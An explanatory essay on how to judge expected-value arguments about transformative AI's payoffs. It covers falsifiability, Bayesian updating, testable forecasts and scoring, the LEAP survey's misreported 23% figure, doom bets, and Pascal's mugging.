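# Telling Warranted from Unfalsifiable Arguments about the Payoffs of Transformative AI

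## What does it mean to test an argument about AI's payoffs?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers have to decide how to treat it before they know how it will turn out. Much of their reasoning relies on payoff arguments, which recommend an action because of the size of a possible gain or loss, weighted by its probability. People use these arguments to call for either halting AI development or speeding it up, and the stakes range from human extinction to the end of most disease. Each side accuses the other of making claims that no evidence could count against. Whether the accusation is fair depends on which part of the argument the critic means.

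### The parts of a payoff argument

The arithmetic underneath is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, so it is a bad buy at a dollar. By the same reckoning, an action that changes the odds of some outcome is worth taking when

probability of the outcome × value at stake × difference the action makes > cost of the action

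The "difference" is the share of the probability that the action removes (or adds). Take a 1% chance of losing something worth $10 million. A measure that removes a tenth of that risk is worth 0.01 × $10 million × 0.1, or $10,000. If the value at stake is large enough, the product stays large even when the probability is tiny. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In less extreme cases, a critic can dispute four numbers, and some are usually better supported than others.

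In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) makes a pessimistic argument of this form. He calculates society's best ratio of safety spending to consumption by multiplying three factors. The first is the value of a life relative to annual consumption per person, which is roughly 180 because US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million. The second is the risk of extinction, which he takes to be 1% over two decades. The third is the effectiveness of spending, which he takes to be 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01% of its current value. The result is 180 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

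Jones puts a question mark after the risk and the effectiveness of spending in his formula, but not after the value of life. Effectiveness is the least certain of the three. Agencies routinely price lives, and surveys record what AI researchers believe about the risk, but for effectiveness Jones has only a figure that seems plausible to him. The recommended spending depends heavily on that figure. In his fuller model, people would pay about 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the part of the risk that money can remove. Jones then subtracts a correction for how well the money works. If a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk, the correction is 20%, and the rough answer is to spend 40% of GDP a year (15.8% when Jones solves the model exactly). If it would eliminate only a sixth, the correction rises to 60% and the rough answer falls to zero, with the risk and the value of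 life unchanged.

One optimistic argument comes from the simplest model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The model compares immediately launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with never launching it, and counts only people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if they survive the launch, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives them an average of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

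The break-even risk depends almost entirely on the size of the gain. Bostrom also considers a success that brings only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, and the same formula then puts the break-even risk at 33%. Nothing about the danger of AI changes between the two cases. The 0.07% annual death rate comes from life tables, which are not evidence that a superintelligence would achieve that rate for everyone. Bostrom treats the model as a starting point and goes on to others in which waiting makes the launch safer.

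### Popper's test

Critics often call factors like these "unfalsifiable". *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. On this reconstruction, he holds that the claims contradict themselves and lack testable hypotheses, which makes them closer to religion than to science. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

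The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, though he used it for a different purpose. In Vienna in 1919, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behavior. Under the theory, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares attempt a rescue.

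Unlike Adler's psychology, Einstein's theory of gravitation made a prediction that could have proved it wrong. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. Popper thought that the absence of a shift would have refuted the theory. He concluded that a good theory rules out some possible observations, and that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a prediction that could have failed.

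But Popper was distinguishing science from non-science. He wrote that his unease about Adler, Freud and Marx did not begin as doubt about whether their theories were true, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed that unscientific theories can be enlightening. Calling a theory unfounded because it is unfalsifiable therefore requires an argument that Popper did not supply. He did insist that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Otherwise its defenders can amend it after every failure, as he believed the Marxists had done.

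### Odds in place of verdicts

Popper's rule gives a yes or a no, and most evidence about AI is too weak for either. Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, work with degrees. They ask how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The answer is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes's theorem turns it into a rule for changing one's mind:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

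Suppose exactly one of ten outcomes must occur. Theory B assigns each outcome a probability of 0.1. Theory A assigns 0.7 to the fourth outcome and about 0.033 to each of the other nine.

| What happens | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Someone at even odds now gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth outcome | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 to 1 for A | 87.5% |
| Any one of the others | 0.033 | 0.1 | 3 to 1 against A | 25% |

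No outcome can refute B, because B gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1. For the same reason, B gains on a rival only when the rival gets things wrong. After three successes in a row, A is favored over B by 343 to 1. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* treats a theory like B as equivalent to answering "I don't know". The eclipse is a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses Eddington's result to illustrate the principle that the more surprising a correct prediction is, the more it should raise belief in the hypothesis behind it.

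The table also shows why it is a mistake to treat every outcome as confirmation. Before the outcome is known, a person at even odds gives the fourth outcome a probability of 0.4, the average of 0.7 and 0.1. They therefore expect to end at 87.5% with probability 0.4 and at 25% with probability 0.6, which averages to the 50% they started with. Evidence that would raise a belief if it came out one way must lower it if it comes out the other. Someone whose fear of catastrophe grows after a quiet year, because they think the danger is hiding, should have been prepared to fear it less after an alarming one. An optimist who takes every failed AI product as a sign that the breakthrough is close makes the same mistake.

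People also have to state their probabilities before they know the outcome. Arbital describes a hypothetical theorist who believes that rocks do what they want, and who claims after each drop to have given 100% probability to whatever the rock did. If the theorist had stated these probabilities before the drop, anyone could have seen that they added up to more than 100%.

In *A mathematical framework for falsifiability* (2015), the physicist Ilya Nemenman argues that scientists who reason this way need no separate rule against unfalsifiable theories. A falsifiable theory that fits the data well eventually beats an unfalsifiable rival, unless the rival started with astronomically better odds. He admits that the method can reject a true theory that happens to be unfalsifiable.

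Boldness has no value by itself, and an undecided forecast about AI may be the right one. In the dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a defender of a Ponzi scheme promises with certainty that investors will get their money back, and sneers at a critic who will say only that the scheme might collapse. Another character replies that if the reasonable chance of collapse is 50%, calling it 0% is no more scientific. If the investors are paid, the likelihood ratio favors the defender's forecast over a 50% forecast by only 2 to 1. If they aren't, the defender's forecast has a likelihood of zero.

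### Unfalsifiable, uncheckable, false

People use "unfalsifiable" for several separate complaints. One is that no observation would count against the claim. "A dangerous AI would hide every sign of danger, so the lack of signs shows how dangerous it is" comes close to this. So does "every harm from AI is a temporary setback on the way to abundance", if the person who says it wouldn't count any harm as evidence against it, however large or lasting. Claims like these are empty, but their defenders can fix them by saying what would count against them.

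Bostrom's claim of a 1,400-year life expectancy can be tested, since a yearly death rate of 1% among people who had the new medicine would contradict it. But that evidence could arrive only after the launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to launch. A prediction of extinction is even harder to check, because nobody would be left to record the result. Neither claim can be checked before the decision, but this is a limit of timing and instruments and has no bearing on whether the claims are true. For example, the planets were already other worlds in 1500, although nobody had a telescope to show it.

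Calling a claim false requires either evidence against it or a low prior, which is the probability assigned to the claim before seeing the evidence. Somebody who rejects an uncheckable claim is usually relying on the prior and would do better to say so, because others can then ask where it came from. Bayes's theorem doesn't determine which priors are reasonable, and Bayesians disagree about it. Great confidence in a claim is suspect when nobody can check the claim and it rests on nothing anyone has checked, whether the claim is that AI will kill everyone or that it won't.

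### A property or a relation?

On internet forums about AI risk, writers have disagreed over whether a single theory can be unfalsifiable. Some hold that the word always describes a relation between two theories. They take "X is unfalsifiable" to mean that X and some rival Y lead people to expect the same observations, at least until a certain date, so Y is exactly as unfalsifiable as X. For example, a pessimist and an optimist might both expect AI to become ever more capable, but disagree over whether catastrophe or prosperity will follow. Each new advance supports both views against that of a sceptic who thought progress would stall, but it doesn't help decide between them, and either could call the other's view unfalsifiable.

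Their opponents keep to the ordinary definition, by which a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. As a counterexample, they compare "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". A return tomorrow would contradict the second claim, but an uneventful day would contradict neither. The relational side replies that anyone who expects a return must give it some chance of happening on any given day, so every uneventful day is slight evidence against it. They also argue that if only strict contradiction counts, the main theories of cosmology are unfalsifiable too, because they give almost any experience at least a tiny probability.

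Suppose one person gives an event a 2% chance each year and another gives it no chance. Ten years without the event have a probability of about 0.82 on the first view (0.98 to the tenth power) and 1 on the second, so someone who began at even odds would now give the first view a 45% probability. A single occurrence would have refuted the second view. The relational side is right that each view can be tested against the other, and its opponents are right that the tests differ enormously in force. The calculation also requires a stated rate, here 2%. If people who expect the event won't name a rate or a date, the ten years without it are not evidence either way, which is a fair complaint against those people only.

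The history of astronomy also gives some support to the relational side. In the nineteenth century, Uranus deviated from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. Mercury deviated too, but in that case Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. On Arbital's account, the cases ended differently because Einstein's theory made Mercury's actual orbit far more probable than Newton's did, while nobody had a comparable rival theory for Uranus. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose criticism of Popper appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids and kept Newton's theory. Likewise, a failed prediction about AI damages a view most when a rival view predicted better.

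### From tested premises to unseen outcomes

People are often justified in believing in outcomes they have not seen. A physicist watching one atom with a half-life of a minute cannot say when it will decay, but can be practically certain that it will do so within the hour. The chance that it survives is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, or about one in a billion billion. The physicist's certainty comes from a law that has been tested on other atoms. Popper explained eclipse forecasts in much the same way, according to the Stanford entry on him. Astronomers combine tested laws of the form "if this happens, that will follow" with the observation that the conditions hold, so they can already be justified in expecting next century's eclipses.

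Popper would have objected to long-range forecasts about AI. He argued that such forecasts work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and that modern society is none of these. He also held that no society can predict its own future knowledge, and the course of AI depends heavily on discoveries that nobody has made yet. These are serious objections to unconditional predictions of extinction or abundance. They are much weaker against conditional claims, such as the claim that a given safeguard cuts a given kind of failure by half, because people can test those one at a time.

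A payoff argument can therefore warrant a conclusion that nobody will observe in time, if the conclusion follows from premises that have passed tests they could have failed. The weakest premise limits how strongly the argument supports the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion needs three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold. The probability that all three hold is about 0.16, and it would rise only to 0.2 even if further work made the first two certain.

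*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a chain of this kind, from observed mechanisms through plausible extrapolations to existential outcomes, and places the greatest uncertainty in the transitions to permanent outcomes. Researchers can investigate the intermediate mechanisms without observing the final outcome. A trial that measured how far a safeguard reduces failures in present systems would bear on Jones's effectiveness factor, and a treatment that halved death rates among older people would bear on Bostrom's 1,400 years. Separate evidence would be needed to show that either effect carries over to a superintelligence.

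## What makes a forecast about AI testable?

Payoff arguments depend on predictions about what AI will do and when, and people often word these predictions so loosely that no result could prove them wrong. The claim that AI will soon transform software engineering, for example, could be made testable in six steps, each of which makes something vague specific. The revised versions below use the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans.

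| Feature | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | AI will soon transform software engineering. | AI will soon complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, with 80% success. |
| A date | AI will soon reach a 40-hour time horizon. | AI will reach a 40-hour time horizon by the end of 2028. |
| Resolution criteria | By the end of 2028, any fair observer will agree that AI has got there. | By 31 December 2028, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for some model. If METR has stopped publishing, three outside experts, named today, will decide. |
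| A stated probability | METR may well publish such a figure by then. | The probability that METR will do so is 70%. |
| Intermediate predictions | Nobody can say how it is going until 2028. | The probability that the figure passes 16 hours by the end of 2027 is 80%. |
| What would change the forecaster's mind | If progress looks slow, the forecaster will think again. | If the figure passes 16 hours in time, the forecaster will raise the 70% to 80%. If it doesn't, they will cut it to 30%. |

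The resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the question, often take the most work because the writers have to imagine how the measurement could go wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The survey asked experts how much of FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, the best AI model would solve by certain dates. Epoch AI, which developed the test, supplies the result. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the original set. If a year passes without results, the institute will consult at least three outside experts. If a model has trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or discard the score.

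Even careful criteria can fail to match the event that people care about. Another of the panel's questions asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The question resolves to "no" unless there is a credible report of a solution from the Clay Institute, so it could resolve to "no" even if a correct proof exists on the closing date.

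Intermediate predictions let readers start checking a forecast sooner. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A milestone is worth checking only if it bears on the final claim, so the last row of the table gives a revised figure for each outcome. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average to the original 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%), as they should.

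A forecast can have all six features and still be useless. The instructions for judging forecasting questions reproduced in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) give "will this coin come up heads?" as an example of a bad question. It is testable, but research would not improve on the obvious answer.

### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

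Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by the end of 2026. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. She cited the coding ability of Anthropic's model Claude, comparing it with that of the company's top engineers. By that standard, the forecast came true.

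The expert panel's 2026 survey used a much stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. A model that excels only at coding falls far short of this, so by this definition the forecast failed. A sceptic who predicted in 2023 that AGI would not arrive by 2026 would likewise be right or wrong depending on the definition.

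Other definitions would divide the cases differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several. One requires a system that can do the work of most human professions as well as a typical person. Another is based on tests of ten domains of human cognition, including reasoning, perception and memory, and a third on measurable effects on the wider economy. A model could pass the cognitive tests years before companies had reorganised enough for it to have a measurable effect on economic growth.

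More evidence about AI won't settle a dispute over the definition of AGI. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. AI companies can't settle the question neutrally either, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits their own plans.

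A written definition helps, but people can still read it differently. Forecasters in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) complained that their definition, AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, was ambiguous. One participant took "almost all" to mean 99% of US jobs. Another noticed that "outperforms" could describe a system able to do the work or one already doing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary contains two definitions. The main text uses the 90% standard, but in a footnote AGI arrives when a system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

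Such differences can move a forecast by decades. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in which the median date for AGI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations". One of the panel's organisers reasonably replied that the two words may not mean the same thing. But anyone who quotes one of the dates as "when researchers expect AGI" has chosen one wording over the other without saying so.

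### Scoring a probability

Once a question has resolved, the usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if such events happen 60% of the time |
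|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.9 does better than a forecast of 0.6 by 0.15 when the event happens and worse by 0.45 when it doesn't. The bolder forecast therefore has the better average score only if the event happens more than three times in four.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected score of

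p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. A rule that scores people by the plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't proper, because someone who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If METR hasn't published the 40-hour figure by the end of 2028, the forecaster who said 70% can answer that they gave failure a 30% chance. A set of forecasts is much easier to discredit. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to each of twenty independent events and only twelve happen. If the 90% had been right, the probability of twelve or fewer would be about 1 in 2,400, so bad luck is no longer a believable excuse. It takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from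 lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If twenty forecasts all assume that new models will keep improving at the present rate, one surprise can make most of them wrong, and eight misses are then closer to one mistake than to eight. Likewise, someone who correctly predicted rapid progress on twenty benchmarks may have been right only about the overall pace.

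### When the answer comes too late

Forecasts about the biggest payoffs are hard to test because the outcome arrives long after the decision or leaves nobody to record it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes feedback on the subject as slow and good proxies as hard to find. To address this, it proposes testing how well forecasters predict each other's forecasts.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main version of this method. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. This lets the organisers give out rewards without waiting a century for the outcome. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural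 one to choose.

But people rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Bob and Charlie no longer have a reason to settle on zero or 100 million if they know that Anna always does the modelling and expect that doing it themselves would lead them to the same number.

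To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments), and a control group had only a lottery. The typical error was almost the same in the accuracy and matching groups (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better) and clearly worse in the control group (−0.34). The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

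This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try, but weaker evidence that the method works for judging distant risks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were trying to match an expert panel rather than each other, which makes the setup closer to a different technique, proxy scoring. In another study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how various US policies would change the number of Covid deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt, so the study couldn't show whether the teams were right.

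The worst problem is shared error. If both groups underestimate the danger of AI, or both exaggerate it, everyone can score well, and anyone who notices the mistake loses money by saying so. Karger and colleagues reply that a panel with a strong record is unlikely to be biased, and that large teams seldom miss useful information. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9 to the fiftieth power). But blind spots that come from a shared assumption aren't independent. Superforecasters also earned their records on questions that people could check, such as elections and economic output, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

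### The 23% that wasn't a probability

A panel can also judge the outcome later. The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-worthy novel and compress years of research into months or even days. In December 2030, the panelists will be asked which scenario best matches what happened. The question will then have an answer on a known date, even if experts still disagree about how far AI has come.

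The answer will be the opinion of a panel whose membership may have changed. The panelists will also have to choose from the listed scenarios. Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. If AI stalls well short of that, "slow" will still be the nearest option, so a high share for it could mean steady progress or hardly any.

The institute also misreported the forecasts. Each expert had estimated what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. In its report of 10 November 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70%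 or 90%, not 55%.

The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. (The numbers come from a similar example by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.) On average, this expert expects 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Another expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to say that it was, should answer 23% rather than 0%.

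Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the method relies on the panel's collective wisdom. After titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer, joined the debate, the institute changed the text. By 2 December, the text said that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, another co-author, maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the results could be left as they were.

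The corrected sentence matches the question that was asked, but respondents may have understood it differently, so nobody can now tell what the 23% measures. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too, since the authors themselves had confused three versions of it.

titotal's proposal was to ask experts for their own probability of each scenario, and then add questions about the panel that the institute can score. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for the probabilities directly, and the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. In its 2026 question about AGI, the panel instead asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A majority either agrees or it doesn't, so a Brier score can apply. It will still measure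 how well people predict what experts say about AI, and experts can be wrong.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A bet gives people a reason to be honest, but a pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by reversing the order of payment. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The resolution criteria are unusually clear, since Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

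The amounts staked are very weak evidence of how likely either of them thought the catastrophe was. Suppose Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100 at 2% a year above inflation, which would give him about $129 by 2030. The bet gets him $200 instead if the world survives, and he has nothing either way if it ends. As long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, he should take the bet whatever he thinks of the risk. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

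The economist Scott Sumner made the matching point about Yudkowsky's side in the comments, asking how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage also doesn't have to be repaid if the world ends. A pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation should therefore borrow from a bank instead of Caplan, so refusing the bet doesn't show insincerity. Yudkowsky's acceptance was also weak evidence of what he believed. He explained that he had recently lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning, so he had the humorous idea of exploiting the pattern by betting on a disaster he wanted to avoid. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date.

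A shorter term makes the bet more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, again adjusted for inflation and due if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means a return of roughly 19% a year or more above inflation. Few people with good credit would borrow at that rate unless they thought they might never have to repay, or wanted to make a point. But a high rate may also compensate the lender for the risk of default, and a person who expects the world to end has less reason than most to save for 2030.

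Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by a given date. It is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at 20%, because that person will probably have to repay the debts.

The sums have also been small, and a commenter on the 2017 bet complained that trivial stakes can't show sincerity about the most important issues of the day. Colbourn has staked more elsewhere. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, supporters of large bets valued them partly because they publicly signal how serious the bettors are. That is a good reason to bet, but it makes the odds harder to read as a probability, because a bettor may accept unfavorable odds for the publicity.

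When both parties to a bet should be around to settle it, the hard part is again the resolution criteria. Holden Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the global economy dramatically, for better or worse, and Caplan doubts that it will do so soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismisses that description of their disagreement as "vague poetry" and sets out literal terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides what is plausible.

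## When should a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide what we do?

A well-worded forecast can still give a probability of one in a billion. If we choose by expected value, even a probability that small can settle the decision when enough is at stake, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion lives has the same expected value as saving one life for certain. This is called Pascalian reasoning, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, and critics often accuse people who worry about AI of relying on it.

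Pascal argued that believing in God is in our interest. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he wrote (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). In modern terms, heaven has infinite value, so even a slight chance of it has infinite expected value, and no finite sacrifice can outweigh it.

The usual reply is that many possible gods offer the same reward. Several religions promise believers eternal bliss. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, describes a hypothetical God of Atheism who hides from the world to test people's scepticism and torments anyone who believes. Since even a billionth of infinity is infinite, the calculation assigns all these faiths the same value and gives no reason to choose one over another.

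### The mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) removed the infinities, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. At first Pascal resists easily. He sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, and when the mugger offers 20,000, he lowers the chance because he doubts that the man has so much money.

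A mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion, or 100 happy days, in return for the one he gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

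Pascal loses because he puts no upper limit on value. The mugger can promise more than 1/*p* days, whatever probability *p* Pascal names. Pascal's best defence is his original one, to doubt bigger promises more, but it works only if his doubt grows at least as fast as the promise.

Yudkowsky argued that a standard way of setting priors doesn't guarantee this. It halves a hypothesis's prior for every bit (a 0 or a 1) in its full description, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. Suppose a stranger promises to save a googol (10^100) lives. As Yudkowsky explains in a sequel, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a full description of a stranger with such powers might well take more than 332 bits, and 332 halvings bring the prior down to about 10^-100, which is low enough to offset the payoff. But the stranger can promise a googolplex of lives instead, a 1 followed by a googol zeros. The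 description hardly gets any longer, so the prior is now far too high to offset the payoff.

By this standard Bostrom's mugger offers too little, because Yudkowsky would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers. At those odds, the promised 1,000 quadrillion days are worth less than the wallet. The problem he had in mind arises with numbers far larger than 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. It can also arise without a mugger, because if possible payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the sum that defines expected value doesn't converge, whatever a person is deciding.

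With finite payoffs, the chance that the stranger will kill a googolplex of people cancels the chance that the stranger will save them only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. Yudkowsky sees no reason why they would be. Suppose both are about 10^-20, and the stranger's promise makes saving people more likely than killing them by one part in a million. The difference is 10^-26. With 10^40 lives at stake, the expected net gain is still 10^14 lives.

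### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, construct a case without the suspicion that may explain why we refuse the mugger. Everyone in it is honest and knows the odds. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

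| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% | 5 × 10^692 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% | 7 × 10^4,997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | 2 × 10^49,978 |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet somebody who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, all of them unattractive. Reckless people will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, so they take every trade. Timid people eventually refuse to accept even a tiny drop in probability, no matter how much the payoff increases. The third option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This allows someone to say that each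 ticket beats the one before it but the last doesn't beat the first.

Denying transitivity leads to a well-known problem that philosophers call a money pump. If a person prefers each ticket to the one before but prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge them a small fee for each swap to a ticket they prefer, until they hold their original ticket again and have less money.

Recklessness is at least consistent when the payoffs are finite, since it follows from maximizing expected years. A common argument for maximizing is that in the long run, over many bets, the average gain is very likely to be close to the expected value. Kosonen describes a case where the long run is instead a reason not to maximize. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin. Heads brings a vast number of happy planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth excruciating pain until the next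 offer. The chance of even one head in 20 million offers is one in a googolplex, but the prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value. If people always accept, they will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

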